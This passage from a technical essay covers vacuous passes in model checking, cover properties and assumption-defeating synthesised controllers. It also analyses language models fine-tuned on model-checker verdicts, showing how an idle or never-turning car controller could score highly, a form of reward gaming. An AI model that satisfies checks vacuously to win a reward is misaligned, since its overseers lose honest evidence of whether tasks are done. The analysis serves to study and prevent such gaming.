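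Armoni and colleagues describe a different experience at Intel. Engineers there found vacuity checks most useful when someone had simplified the model or added assumptions to make model checking feasible and had accidentally removed something important. In one design, a wrong assumption about the environment held a signal at false, so a rule about two consecutive events passed. This is an example of the fourth route, although no optimiser was involved.

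To decide whether a pass is vacuous, a model checker only has to test the elementary statements (req, ready and grant in the arbiter's rule), because if a larger part of the formula is irrelevant, so is everything inside it. But testing the larger parts as well often gives a better diagnosis. In the Intel example, replacing the whole second event gave a short formula that made the mistake clear, while replacing one signal inside it gave a long formula that few people could interpret.

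Some tests are redundant. For example, replacing X grant with false and replacing grant with false give equivalent formulas on infinite executions. However, the parts of a trigger need separate tests. If the arbiter keeps ready off, the trigger as a whole is relevant, because replacing it with true gives G X grant, which fails. But req alone is irrelevant, because replacing it with true gives G(ready → X grant), which holds when ready is never on. From this difference, the engineer can see that ready is blocking the requests.

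### What the extra checks cost

In theory, vacuity detection takes modest extra time. LTL model checking takes time proportional to the size of the model and, in the worst case, exponential in the length of the formula. Testing one occurrence of a subformula takes one more run on a formula of about the same length. Testing every subformula multiplies the time by at most the number of subformulas.

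The extra time varies widely in practice. Armoni and colleagues timed seven properties of Intel processor designs with Forecast, a model checker that explores sets of states symbolically. For one property with 5 extra formulas, model checking took 1,936 seconds and the vacuity tests took another 2,051. For another with only 4 extra formulas, model checking took 611 seconds and the vacuity tests took 16,132, about 26 times as long. A property with 129 extra formulas took 5,429 seconds to check, and its vacuity tests had not finished after more than 67,000 seconds.

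A bounded model checker can be much faster, because the stricter formulas should fail on a sound design and bounded checkers are good at finding failures. Intel's bounded tool, Thunder, refuted all 4 formulas in the second example in 25 seconds. It is slow when a pass is vacuous, because a stricter formula then holds and has no counterexample to find. On one property with 17 extra formulas, Thunder had not resolved 5 of them after eight hours, and Forecast confirmed that those 5 held.

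Purandare and Somenzi save time by checking a formula and its stricter versions together. Their tool starts with the smallest parts of the formula and computes the set of states that satisfy each part. Replacing a positive part by false can only shrink these sets, and replacing a negative part by true can only enlarge the set for that part. The result for either version therefore bounds the result for the other, and the tool can start its next calculation from that bound. They report very small overhead for a thorough check, and occasionally a shorter total time than plain model checking. The worst case is still quadratic in the length of the formula. Their algorithm is for CTL, the branching-time logic, so the saving does not automatically carry over to an LTL tool.

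### Signals that occur more than once

The substitution method requires all replaced occurrences to have the same polarity. Armoni and colleagues give the example G(p → p), which holds in every model because any statement implies itself, so p is intuitively irrelevant. But replacing only the first p with true gives G p, and replacing only the second with false gives G ¬p. Both of these can fail, so each occurrence looks relevant when tested alone.

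Replacing all occurrences together requires deciding which replacements count. The IBM definition allows any formula, but Armoni and colleagues show that whether a pass is vacuous then depends on unrelated details of the model. For example, if a model's only signal p is always on, the specification p → X p passes vacuously, because any formula built from p alone has the same value at every step and can replace p without making the specification fail. If the model also has an unrelated signal q that starts on and then switches off, replacing p with q gives q → X q, which fails. The pass is then no longer vacuous, even though p behaves as before.

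They propose to replace ψ by a new signal x that may be on or off at every step, independently of everything else. The subformula is irrelevant if the specification holds for all such choices:

M ⊨ ∀x φ[ψ ← x].

This is called trace vacuity because x is chosen separately for each execution, or trace. In the example, x can be on at the first step and off at the second, so p is relevant with or without q. *Enhanced Vacuity Detection* also considers a version in which x must have the same value whenever the execution returns to the same state. More passes count as vacuous under that version, but deciding it is co-NP-complete in the size of the model, which rules it out for large designs.

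Checking trace vacuity adds only one variable to the model. In NuSMV, the engineer declares a Boolean variable x, never assigns it a value, writes x in place of ψ, and runs the ordinary LTL check. *Regular Vacuity* (2005) also uses a universally quantified statement. When ψ occurs only once and has a definite polarity, all these definitions give the same result as substituting true or false, so the choice of definition doesn't matter for the arbiter's original rule.

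The definition of vacuity is less settled for branching-time logics. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (Gurfinkel and Chechik, 2010) shows that trace vacuity is sensitive to irrelevant changes in these logics, and proposes a definition that gives the same answer for all models with equivalent behaviour. This definition agrees with trace vacuity on LTL. Deciding vacuity under it is EXPTIME-complete for full CTL, but for formulas that quantify only over all executions, detecting vacuous passes reduces to ordinary model checking.

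Even in LTL, the choice between single occurrences and whole subformulas can decide whether the check catches a useless arbiter. Suppose an engineer merges the two rules about grants into one:

G((req ∧ ready) ↔ X grant).

The arbiter sets `ready := !req` and `grant := FALSE`. Req and ready are never on together and no grant ever comes, so both sides of the rule are always false and the rule holds. But no subformula is irrelevant under trace vacuity, because the rule can fail when a free signal x replaces any of them. If x replaces grant, the right side can be true while the left side is false. If x replaces req, the left side is true whenever ready and x are both on, but no grant follows. The other replacements break the rule in the same way.

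If the engineer writes the same rule as two implications, testing single occurrences finds the problem. The design still passes when the grant in the first implication is replaced with false, and when the trigger of the second is replaced with true. The two specifications are logically equivalent and the arbiter is the same, but a check limited to whole subformulas accepts the design. Armoni and colleagues recommend testing both occurrences and subformulas, and let the user decide which warnings to ignore. For the double arrow, the tool would also have to split the operator into two implications before testing.

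### Which vacuous passes indicate a problem?

Beer and colleagues reported that, in their experience, typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first formal-verification runs on a new hardware design, and that such passes "always point to a real problem" in the design, the specification or the environment. For about 10% of the specifications that passed non-vacuously, a person reading the execution produced as an interesting witness found a problem, so a non-vacuous pass did not guarantee that the design behaved as intended.

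These figures summarize one group's experience with human-written hardware specifications at an early stage, when modelling mistakes are common, and they come from a check that examined only one part of each formula. They are therefore a poor estimate for mature specifications or for designs that a trained model produces. More thorough checks also flag things that don't need repair.

Purandare and Somenzi give an example of a vacuity warning that doesn't reveal a real problem. In their model, philosophers share chopsticks, and a rule forbids a philosopher and her right-hand neighbour from both holding the chopstick between them. The rule describes the philosopher's side of this as "she holds the right chopstick or both", and the model stores that information in two bits, one for each hand. The check flags the rule because one bit would have been enough, even though the shorter version means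 exactly the same thing.

A useful arbiter can set off a warning too. Give it a third output, wait, which tells the client to try again later, and use the rule

G((req ∧ ready) → X(grant ∨ wait)).

An arbiter that grants every accepted request immediately never needs to switch wait on. The rule still holds when wait is replaced by false, so it passes vacuously under the IBM definition, even though immediate grants are ideal for the client.

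*How Vacuous Is Vacuous?* describes a finer diagnosis, mutual vacuity, which distinguishes a redundant response from a rule that never applies. Subformulas are mutually irrelevant if they can all change at the same time, independently, without affecting the result. If an arbiter switches on both grant and wait after every accepted request, each output is irrelevant on its own, because the other still satisfies the formula. Replacing both with false gives G ¬(req ∧ ready), which fails, so the two are not mutually irrelevant and some request must have been accepted. In an arbiter that never accepts a request, grant and wait are mutually irrelevant.

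Checking combinations of n elementary statements to find all mutually irrelevant sets can require solving up to 3ⁿ model-checking problems, or 81 for the four signals in this rule. Gurfinkel and Chechik propose a model checker that uses more than two truth values and tracks the combinations in a single computation. The worst case is still exponential, and they only conjecture that the method would be feasible in practice.

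In *Vacuity in practice* (2015), Ben-David, Copty and colleagues instead look for fewer kinds of vacuity. They object that some definitions need computationally intensive algorithms, so a user may wait a long time for vacuities that engineers do not regard as a problem. Ben-David had also worked on the original IBM definition.

Ben-David and colleagues' alternative is temporal antecedent failure, which concerns triggers that unfold over several steps. For example, a rule may require a grant after a request is accepted and a signal called busy then stays on for two steps. If busy never stays on that long after an accepted request, the rule never requires a grant. A test that only checks whether requests arrive would miss this. Ben-David and colleagues report that in their experience such vacuity always indicates a problem in the model, the environment or the formula, and that it is very easy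 to detect. The definition uses regular expressions, which common hardware property languages use to describe sequences of events.

The narrower test does not flag the arbiter that never needs wait or the philosophers' two bits. It also misses the permanent grant, because that rule's trigger does occur.

*Timed Vacuity* extends vacuity checking to real-time rules and their time limits. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* covers specifications that are vacuous in every system, so changing the design cannot help.

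### Cover properties

Hardware engineers often use a simpler form of the check, the cover property. It names an event or a sequence of events and instructs the tool to find at least one execution in which it happens. In SystemVerilog, a standard language for hardware design and verification, a cover property for the arbiter's trigger is

```
cover property (@(posedge clk) req && ready);
```

The expression in brackets after @ makes the tool sample the signals at each clock tick. If the tool finds an execution in which the trigger occurs, it returns that execution as a trace the engineer can inspect like any other. If it proves that no such execution exists, the rule with this trigger can only have passed vacuously.

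NuSMV can do the same with a formula that should fail, here G !(req & ready). Replacing X grant with false gives the same formula, so for a simple "whenever A, then B" rule the cover property and the first vacuity test are the same check. Armoni and colleagues wrote in 2003 that, as far as they knew, hand-written checks of this kind were the usual approach in industry. They mention FormalCheck, a commercial tool whose "sanity checks" included a search for triggers that can never occur. *Timed Vacuity* describes vacuity detection as part of most industrial model-checking tools.

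A cover property on the trigger detects the arbiter that is never ready and the constraint that removes all requests. It also detects the arbiter that satisfies G((req ∧ ready) ↔ X grant) by never accepting anything, which trace vacuity on whole subformulas misses. The cover property doesn't depend on how the engineer arranged the rest of the formula.

It is weaker against deadlocks. A tool can reach the trigger with a finite execution, and that execution may stop there. Including the response in the cover property helps:

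```
cover property (@(posedge clk) (req && ready) ##1 grant);
```

Here ##1 means "one step later". In the arbiter that deadlocks after each accepted request, no execution contains both events, so the tool reports this longer property as unreachable.

The longer cover property still accepts the permanent grant. An engineer who wants to exclude that design needs a second one, for a step without an accepted request followed by a step without a grant:

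```
cover property (@(posedge clk) !(req && ready) ##1 !grant);
```

Cover properties are also a poor test for an assumption such as GF(req ∧ ready). An arbiter may accept and grant one request and then keep ready off forever. It reaches all three cover properties, but it satisfies GF(req ∧ ready) → GF grant only because it makes the assumption false. To catch it, the engineer has to check FG ¬(req ∧ ready), which means that from some point on the arbiter never accepts a request. No finite execution can witness this formula, and a counterexample to it must contain a loop in which the arbiter accepts a request on every pass.

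## How many driving rules can a car that never moves satisfy?

The driving study by Yang and colleagues is an early case of training a language model on a model checker's verdicts. The paper prints all 15 of its traffic rules, which is enough to calculate how a useless controller would score. A car that receives the command "stop" at every step satisfies 12 of them, and one that ignores every request to turn can satisfy all 15. The paper does not report these counts.

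### From written steps to a score

The model trained in the study is Llama 2 7B, an open language model from Meta with about seven billion parameters. Given a prompt such as "Steps for 'turn right at traffic light'", it writes a short numbered list. It is then prompted to rephrase the list in a fixed vocabulary of ten observations, such as "car from left", and four actions: stop, turn left, turn right and go straight.

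GLM2FSA, a method Yang and colleagues introduced in 2022, then converts the list into a state machine, with each step becoming a state. The parser treats a phrase like "turn right" as an action unless a keyword such as "if" marks it as a condition.

NuSMV checked each resulting controller against the 15 rules, and the researchers ranked responses by how many rules their controllers satisfied to get about 3,000 pairs for DPO. During training they saved the model every 20 epochs (passes through the data) and tested it on tasks from the training set and on new ones. The share of rules satisfied rose on both. Overall, it rose from 60% to above 90%, or from 9 rules per controller to more than 13.5.

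This reward can correct real mistakes. Before fine-tuning, the model's right-turn controller checked for cars from the left, then for pedestrians, then turned. NuSMV found an execution in which a car arrives from the left just after the pedestrian check, and the controller turns anyway. The fine-tuned model's controller checks for cars and pedestrians at the same time and passes all 15 rules.

### A controller that always stops

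Suppose a controller outputs "stop" at every step, and every observation in the rules can occur, including green lights and stop signs. The table shows whether this parked car satisfies each rule. The last column gives a stricter formula that the car also satisfies, formed by replacing one part of the rule with true or false. If such a formula exists, the pass is vacuous under the substitution test.

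| | Rule | Parked car | Stricter formula that also holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | G(pedestrian → F stop) | Passes | GF stop |
| 2 | G((opposite car ∧ ¬green left-turn light) → ¬turn left) | Passes | G ¬turn left |
| 3 | G(¬green traffic light → ¬go straight) | Passes | G ¬go straight |
| 4 | G(stop sign → F stop) | Passes | GF stop |
| 5 | G((car from left ∨ pedestrian at right) → ¬turn right) | Passes | G ¬turn right |
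| 6 | G(stop ∨ go straight ∨ turn left ∨ turn right) | Passes | G stop |
| 7 | F(green traffic light ∨ green left-turn light) → F ¬stop | **Fails** | |
| 8 | G(¬green traffic light → F stop) | Passes | GF stop |
| 9 | G(car from left → ¬(turn left ∨ turn right)) | Passes | G ¬(turn left ∨ turn right) |
| 10 | G(green traffic light → F ¬stop) | **Fails** | |
| 11 | G((turn right ∧ ¬green traffic light) → ¬car from left) | Passes | G ¬(turn right ∧ ¬green traffic light) |
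| 12 | G((turn left ∧ ¬green left-turn light) → (¬car from right ∧ ¬car from left ∧ ¬opposite car)) | Passes | G ¬(turn left ∧ ¬green left-turn light) |
| 13 | G((stop sign ∧ ¬car from left ∧ ¬car from right) → F ¬stop) | **Fails** | |
| 14 | G(go straight → ¬pedestrian in front) | Passes | G ¬go straight |
| 15 | G((turn right ∧ stop sign) → ¬car from left) | Passes | G ¬(turn right ∧ stop sign) |

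The parked car satisfies 12 of the 15 rules (80%), all vacuously. In rules 1 to 5, 8 and 9, the car does what the rule requires whether or not the trigger occurs. In rules 11, 12, 14 and 15, the trigger includes a movement, so it never occurs. Rule 6 requires one of four actions at every step, and the car satisfies it with the same action each time.

Before training, the model's responses satisfied 9 rules on average, and a response with that score would have lost a comparison with one that kept the car parked. If the model had produced some parked-car responses early on, DPO would have made them more likely. Their advantage would have disappeared once most responses satisfied 13 rules or more.

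The count depends on how one reads rule 7, which the paper prints with an unmatched bracket. The table uses the reading "if a light is ever green, the car must at some point not stop". If the whole implication belongs inside the first F, the parked car passes if there is any moment when neither light is green, and its score rises to 13.

The count also depends on the environment model. Yang and colleagues built a separate model for each kind of road layout, including traffic lights, a two-way stop sign, a roundabout and a wide median, and combined them into one. But their worked examples check each controller in the model of a single layout. At a traffic light with no stop sign, nothing can trigger rule 13, so the parked car satisfies 13 rules, or 87%.

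On a layout with neither a green light nor a stop sign, the parked car would pass all 15 rules. A car that drives straight would break rule 3, because the light is never green. At a stop sign without a traffic light, the parked car breaks only rule 13. A car that waits its turn and then drives straight breaks rule 3, so it can't score higher than the parked car's 14. The combined model avoids some of this because it includes green lights and stop signs somewhere, and the parked car has to satisfy each rule from every initial state.

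A controller can satisfy 14 rules even when every trigger is possible. The paper's definition of a controller allows an empty output, meaning "no operation". A controller that alternates between "stop" and no command satisfies the rules that require stopping, and it also satisfies rules 7, 10 and 13, because a step with no command counts as "not stop". It fails only rule 6. If a car without a command stays where it is, this car never moves and still satisfies 93% of the rules. The NuSMV files in the paper's appendix would exclude this controller, because they allow exactly four values for the action, none of them empty.

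### A controller that never turns

Rules 7, 10 and 13 are the only ones that require movement, and going straight is enough for all three. Six of the 15 rules restrict turning, but none of the 15 requires it. The list is the same for every task, so a controller for "turn left" is checked against the same rules as one for "turn right".

Consider a controller that goes straight when the traffic light is green and no pedestrian is in front, and otherwise stops. In NuSMV, its essential part is

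```
VAR
  green : boolean;  ped_in_front : boolean;
DEFINE
  go_straight := green & !ped_in_front;
  stop := !go_straight;
JUSTICE green & !ped_in_front
JUSTICE !green
```

The two JUSTICE lines say that a green light with a clear road keeps recurring, and so does a light that isn't green. Under these conditions, the controller passes all 15 rules:

- It stops again and again, so it satisfies rules 1, 4 and 8.
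- It moves again and again, so it satisfies rules 7, 10 and 13.
- It goes straight only on green and only without a pedestrian in front, as rules 3 and 14 require.
- It always outputs one of the four actions, as rule 6 requires.
- It never turns, so it can't break rules 2, 5, 9, 11, 12 or 15.

The conditions matter because the controller would break rule 10 if a pedestrian could stand in front of the car forever. Any other controller that waited for that pedestrian would break it too. Both conditions are reasonable for a working light at an ordinary crossing.

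This car drives straight on when asked to turn left, but it still gets the highest possible score. The vacuity test flags 13 of its 15 passes, all except rules 3 and 14, but a car that drives properly also passes some of these rules vacuously.

The result relies on the paper's formal definition of the product, in which an observation and the car's response to it occur in the same step. The NuSMV files in the appendix instead set `next(action)`, so the car acts one step after it observes. The light could turn red in between, and a car that had seen green would then break rule 3.

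That delay would also be a problem for the fine-tuned right-turn controller in the appendix. The controller turns one step after seeing no car from the left, and the file allows a car to arrive during that step. As printed, the controller can therefore break one of the file's two rules, which forbids turning right in front of such a car. The formal definition is probably a better guide to what the researchers meant to check.

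### Evidence from the trained model

Yang and colleagues report no vacuity check, but nothing in their paper shows that the trained model learned to park or to ignore turns. Both of the fine-tuned controllers they print make turns. For a left turn, the fine-tuned model's instructions are to stop if the left-turn light is not green and to turn left if it is. The earlier version failed rule 12, and the new one passes every rule.

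The final score also limits how common parked cars could have been. If every trigger can occur and rule 7 is read as in the table, a parked car satisfies 12 rules. For the average to exceed 13.5, fewer than half of the responses could have been parked cars, even if all the others had perfect scores. The score sets no such limit on cars that go straight instead of turning, because they can have perfect scores.

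The model still seems unlikely to have switched to them. The prompt names the turn, so Llama 2 probably included a turn in most of its answers before training. But the reward did not favor keeping the turn, since a response that turned safely could have scored the same as one that went straight on green.

The researchers also ran controllers in Carla, a driving simulator. They recorded what the car observed and did in each run and calculated the percentage of runs that satisfied each rule. The published comparison covers rules 1 to 5, and all five percentages were higher after fine-tuning. The researchers conclude that simulation gives feedback consistent with the model checker's. But the parked car would score 100% on all five rules, so the comparison can't show whether the cars completed their turns after fine-tuning. Another experiment, which compared how accurately a vision model detects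 objects in simulated and real images, didn't measure completed turns either.

One formula in the appendix does address the problem. The NuSMV file for the left turn includes

G F turn_left,

which requires the car to turn left again and again. Both the parked car and the car that only goes straight fail it. The paper labels it a sample and leaves it out of the 15 rules, and the file for the right turn has no equivalent. Such a rule also needs an assumption about the environment. If the left-turn light could stay red forever, a law-abiding car would fail it too.

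### Later systems that train on verdicts

The later paper *Joint Verification and Refinement of Language Models for Safety-Constrained Planning* (2024) replaces the ranking with a filter. A language model writes executable plans, a program converts each plan into a state machine, and a verifier checks the state machine against the specifications. Plans that satisfy every specification become examples for supervised fine-tuning, paired with their task descriptions. If the specifications only forbid things, a plan that keeps the robot still will pass the filter and enter the training data as a correct answer to the task. A ranking would at least favor plans that satisfy more specifications, but the filter treats all passing plans equally.

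Yang, Bhatt and colleagues (2025), in *RepV*, put a learned verifier between the model checker, NuSMV, and the planner being trained. They used NuSMV to label 400 robot plans, then trained a small network on the labels to estimate how likely a language model's judgement of a plan is to agree with NuSMV's. They fine-tuned the planner on plans whose estimated probability of following their rule was at least 0.8. A second version used DPO, preferring the plan with the higher estimate in each pair. Both versions had compliance rates 10% to 20% above the baselines across four robot settings. A model checker labelled the 160 test samples.

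Such labels don't train a verifier to distinguish a vacuous pass from any other pass. One of the formal rules in *RepV* forbids the robot to send a velocity command at the step after it sees a pedestrian, so a robot that never sends one satisfies the rule. Another rule, for a walking robot indoors, is harder to satisfy by doing nothing: "Bypass the obstacles; do not stop." *RepV* reports that the robots completed their tasks in physical demonstrations, but its compliance rate doesn't measure completion, and its method has no vacuity check.

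The same group paid more attention to this problem the following year in *VASO* (Yang, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026). *VASO* no longer changes the language model's weights. It converts each counterexample into written feedback, which a language model uses to revise a reusable "skill", a text that guides the robot's plans. The skill is therefore still optimised against a model checker. The paper's 11 rules include F(linear_velocity > 0), which requires a drone to move at some point. A drone that never takes off would fail this rule but pass the other five drone rules.

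The researchers also measured whether the robots finished their tasks. For new prompts, the skills satisfied 92% to 100% of the rules and completed 80% to 96% of the tasks. In a separate test, 97% of the plans remained feasible, and the researchers argue from this that the feedback did more than encourage "conservative safe behavior". These results are much stronger evidence than a compliance rate alone that the robots didn't generally become idle, but they don't show which passes were vacuous.

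*VASO* also checks each skill's rules for contradictions before any planning. The model checker searches for an execution that satisfies all the rules together, and the system asks for a new version if there is none. In the first round, 89% of the skills passed, and 97% did after one revision. This check resembles a vacuity test, but it can't detect an idle plan, because the execution it finds may be one in which the robot never moves.

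### Circuits and industrial controllers

Several systems that train language models to write circuits take their reward from tests instead of model checking. They produce Verilog, a language for describing hardware:

- *VeriReason* (2025) generates at least 100 test inputs for each specification and uses the results as a reward.
- *ChipSeek* (2025) gives its functional reward only if the circuit passes every test in simulation.
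- *QiMeng-SALV* (2025) feeds random inputs to the generated circuit and to a reference design, compares their output signals, and uses the results to build pairs for DPO.

An idle arbiter would normally fail such tests because the expected output includes a grant, which it never produces. This protection depends on having a reference design or expected outputs in advance, and it covers only the inputs tested. *ChipSeek* also rewards circuits for low power, short delay and small area. An idle circuit would do very well on all three, so it matters that *ChipSeek* puts the functional test first and computes a higher-level reward only if the one below it is positive.

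In industrial control, the published examples use verification to revise programs. *Trace2ST* (2026) describes two earlier systems, LLM4PLC and Agents4PLC, that added compilers and formal verification to the loop when a language model writes code for programmable logic controllers, the computers that run factory equipment. Such a loop can also stop at a program that passes vacuously, but that program doesn't change how the model writes the next one, whereas in training it could.

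The same is true of *Natural Synthesis* (2026), in which language models write circuits from temporal-logic specifications and revise them when nuXmv returns a counterexample. GPT-5.5 solved 1,392 of 1,586 competition problems on the first attempt and 1,467 after two rounds of feedback, while the best dedicated tool solved 1,297. For problems that have a solution, a circuit counts as correct if nuXmv accepts it.

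Whether an idle circuit passes depends on the specification. One example in the paper is a detector that signals when all 27 clients have finished. The specification forbids the signal before then, and a detector that never signals would satisfy that requirement. But the specification also requires a signal whenever all the clients finish, so a detector that never signals fails.

*Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?* blocks one kind of vacuous pass by running nuXmv with the totality check on. The stated reason is that a language model might otherwise be "cheating" by writing a controller that deadlocks. The prompt also forbids INIT and TRANS sections and tells the model to declare the inputs in a form that it can't assign. GPT-5 solved 229 of 433 problems under these restrictions. An arbiter that keeps its ready signal off would still comply with all of these restrictions.

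## Why do synthesis tools return systems that defeat their own assumptions?

Dedicated synthesis tools can also return useless controllers. These tools don't maximise a reward or start from a model whose earlier behaviour could persist, so if a controller is useless, the specification must have allowed it.

### A game against the environment

Synthesis theory describes the task as an infinitely long game in which the environment chooses the inputs and the system chooses the outputs. *The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems* (Kress-Gazit and Torfah, 2019) explains that a controller is a winning strategy for the system. Such a strategy satisfies the specification whatever inputs arrive, and the specification is realizable if one exists.

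In one example, an arbiter for two clients has to answer every request eventually, but it may grant access only while an input *a* is on. No arbiter can do this, because the environment can send one request and then keep *a* off forever. The engineer can make the specification realizable by assuming GF *a*, meaning that *a* is on infinitely often.

With assumptions, the specification has the form

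Ass → Gua,

where Ass stands for the assumptions and Gua for the guarantees. An execution satisfies it if the guarantees hold or if an assumption fails, so the system has two ways to win. With GF a, the second way is closed, since nothing the arbiter does can stop the environment from switching a on. It opens when an assumption describes how the environment reacts to the system.

Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, compare this to a coach who promises the team's owners a win, provided that none of the players gets injured. The coach can keep the promise by injuring a player. Their formal example is an arbiter with one input r (a request) and one output g (a grant):

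(GF r ∧ G(r → X(¬r W g))) → G(r → X g).

The formula ¬r W g, where W is the "weak until" operator, means that no request comes before the next grant, and that none ever comes if there is no grant. The client is therefore supposed to keep making requests forever, but never to repeat a request before it is granted. In return, the arbiter must answer each request at the next step.

An arbiter that never grants anything satisfies this specification. After the client sends its first request, it can send another, which breaks the second assumption, or wait forever, which breaks the first. A client that never sends a request also breaks the first. Every execution therefore violates an assumption, so the specification never requires the arbiter to grant a request.

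Unlike the arbiter that holds ready low, this one can't block requests. It wins by ignoring them.

A second arbiter, which copies each request to the grant output one step later, satisfies the same specification. The formula doesn't rank the two, so the choice depends on the tool's algorithm. A tool that looks for the smallest system would choose the useless arbiter, which needs only one state, while the useful one needs more to record whether a request has just arrived. Bloem and colleagues similarly note that, for another arbiter, optimising for circuit size may exploit the freedom that a violated assumption leaves.

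### Four goals for a synthesised system

Bloem and colleagues propose four goals:

- **Be Correct:** fulfil the guarantees if the environment fulfils the assumptions.
- **Don't be Lazy:** fulfil the guarantees as well as possible, in as many situations as possible, even when the assumptions fail.
- **Never Give Up:** if no strategy can enforce the guarantees against every environment, still fulfil them when the environment makes it possible.
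- **Cooperate:** if possible, allow or help the environment to fulfil the assumptions.

Standard synthesis aims only for correct behavior while the assumptions hold, not for reasonable behavior after they fail. For example, suppose a flight control system is built on the assumption that fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. If too many arrive, the assumption has failed permanently, and the system is allowed to stop serving all planes. It would be much better to ignore the extra plane or respond a bit more slowly.

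The same system illustrates the third goal. It may be able to handle far more than 100 planes, as long as they don't all signal an emergency at once. But a tool that accounts only for the worst case treats the requirements as impossible to meet with more than 100 planes, so the system it produces may then do anything.

The goals also imply different scores for the same execution. The paper gives three sets of payoffs, in which only the order of the numbers within a column matters:

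| What happens in the execution | Standard | Error-resilient | Cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions fail, guarantees fail | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Assumptions hold, guarantees fail | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Assumptions fail, guarantees hold | 1 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Assumptions hold, guarantees hold | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Whenever a client makes a request, the arbiter that never grants falls in the first row. It gets the best possible score in the standard column and the worst in the cooperative one, below even an arbiter that fails a client who meets the assumptions. The error-resilient payoffs favour an arbiter that grants, but they don't reward it for helping the client meet the assumptions.

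### Where the alternatives fall short

Bloem and colleagues review about ten alternatives to the plain implication and conclude that none meets all four goals.

| Approach | What it changes | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Strict semantics | The system may not break a guarantee with a deadline while the environment still meets its own such conditions | The system can still defeat an assumption if its guarantee has no deadline |
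| Error-resilient synthesis | The system tolerates some violations, for example up to k between well-behaved periods | It doesn't help outside the tolerated cases |
| Robust synthesis | Small violations of the assumptions may cause only small violations of the guarantees | It optimises for the worst case, so the system may be lazy in a friendlier environment |
| Quantitative synthesis | Unwanted events, such as unnecessary grants, have a cost | A single number may not capture what makes a system desirable |
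| Computed assumptions | A tool finds assumptions that make the specification realizable | The system promises nothing once the environment breaks them |
| Best-effort strategies | In situations it can't be sure of winning, the system uses a strategy that no other strategy dominates | A defeated assumption still counts as a win |
| Fallback to a human | The controller warns an operator before it may fail | It needs an operator |
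| Markov decision processes | The environment behaves randomly, with known probabilities | The best strategy against chance may lose to a hostile environment |
| Assume-guarantee synthesis | The tool designs both sides, and each must work with any correct version of the other | There may be no solution |
| Rational synthesis | Every component pursues a goal of its own | The others must keep to the strategies that the tool computed for them |

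Assume-guarantee synthesis comes closest to the fourth goal, and one of the paper's examples shows its limit. The first process must switch its output on infinitely often, but never twice in a row. The second must copy that output one step later and must also have its own output on at least every second step. Both can succeed if the first process alternates between on and off. But the first process would also be correct if it switched on only every third step, and then the second couldn't meet both requirements. No second process works with every correct first one, so the method finds no solution.

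### Strict semantics

The first row of the table matters most in practice because many tools for robots and hardware already work this way. They accept a restricted form of LTL called GR(1) (generalized reactivity of rank 1), which takes much less computation to solve than full LTL. GR(1) separates safety conditions from liveness conditions. An execution that breaks a safety condition, such as "a grant follows at the next step", does so at a definite step. A liveness condition, such as "a grant eventually follows", has no deadline, so no finite execution can break it.

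Under the strict reading, the system must keep its safety guarantees for as long as the environment keeps its safety assumptions. This rules out the arbiter that never grants, because it breaks G(r → X g) one step after the first request, when the client hasn't yet violated any assumption.

The protection disappears if the engineer relaxes the guarantee to G(r → F g). An arbiter that never grants then breaks no safety guarantee at any step, and the client must still eventually violate an assumption. Bloem and colleagues give this as an example of behavior the strict reading does not rule out.

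The strict reading can also make a specification unrealizable. In an example from *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis* (2014), the environment must switch a signal q on at least once every two rounds, but may do so only while the system's signal r is on. If the system keeps r off for two rounds, the environment must break one of these rules. But keeping r off would also break the system's own guarantees, so the strict reading forbids it, and the tool reports that no system exists. Under the plain implication, the system could win by breaking its guarantees first. "Unrealizable" is probably the more useful answer for the engineer, because it shows that something is wrong with the specification.

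### Assumptions that the system can't falsify

An engineer can also change the assumptions. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann, 2008) shows how to compute assumptions that make an unrealizable specification realizable. It requires that the environment can satisfy the assumption whatever the system outputs. The arbiter's two assumptions fail this requirement because no client can satisfy both if the arbiter never issues a grant.

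A tool can test the requirement by swapping the two players and checking whether the environment has a winning strategy for the assumptions. If it does, no synthesised system can prevent the environment from meeting them. Bloem and colleagues consider this condition "rather strong", because many reasonable assumptions can be met only if the system cooperates.

The arbiter's specification can be repaired, however, by replacing GF r with GF(r ∨ waiting), where the signal waiting stays on from each request until its grant. The client now has to make further requests only when it isn't waiting for a grant, and it can always do that. If the arbiter never grants, waiting stays on forever after the first request, so the assumptions hold and the missing grant breaks the guarantee.

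An assumption can pass the test and still be stronger than necessary. Chatterjee and colleagues describe a system that must eventually grant every request, starting from the next step, and must keep the grant off for one step after each grant or cancel signal. The environment can prevent the system from meeting this specification by sending cancel at every step. Assuming G ¬cancel makes the specification realizable, and the environment can easily comply, but the resulting system would ignore cancel. The weaker assumption G(req → X F ¬cancel), which says that each request is eventually followed by a step without a cancel signal, is also sufficient. In some cases no unique weakest assumption exists, so a tool can't always choose the weakest.

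For GR(1) specifications, the corresponding property is well-separation. In *Realizability Is Not Enough*, Conner, Luzier and colleagues (2026) add a check for it to a tool chain that synthesises robot controllers. The check keeps the assumptions, drops the system's initial conditions and safety guarantees, and replaces its liveness guarantee with false. The system can't satisfy false, so it can win this modified game only by making the environment break an assumption. If it can do so from at least one state that the environment can reach, the specification is not well-separated. The tool reports whether the problem exists from the start or only in some later state, and which assumptions are responsible.

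The concern is practical in robot control. Conner and colleagues compared two ways of writing the liveness conditions for actions that can fail and need a retry, in six comparisons from four domains. One formulation, combined with a memory of unfinished actions, could produce realizable strategies that enter a cycle from which the robot can never reach its goal. According to the paper, this can happen when a specification permits an action to fail repeatedly or when the execution can violate an assumption. A separate audit checks the finished strategy for these cycles, and the tool chain does not build a controller that contains one, whereas a failed well-separation check produces only a diagnosis.

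### Objectives that require cooperation

Not every useful specification is well-separated, so some methods change the objective instead. Conner and colleagues mention "kind" controllers, which avoid exploiting such assumptions when such a controller exists. They also mention two methods that require every point in every execution to have some continuation on which the environment meets the assumptions.

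The requirement is that, at every point in an execution, some continuation satisfies the assumptions. A correct system fulfils its guarantees on every execution that satisfies the assumptions, so the guarantees hold on that continuation too. The arbiter that never grants violates the requirement after the first request, because no continuation can then satisfy the client's assumptions.

The requirement also rejects an arbiter that serves only clients who make a request at the first step. But it accepts the arbiter that always grants, because that arbiter never prevents the client from behaving well.

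### Adding witnesses to the specification

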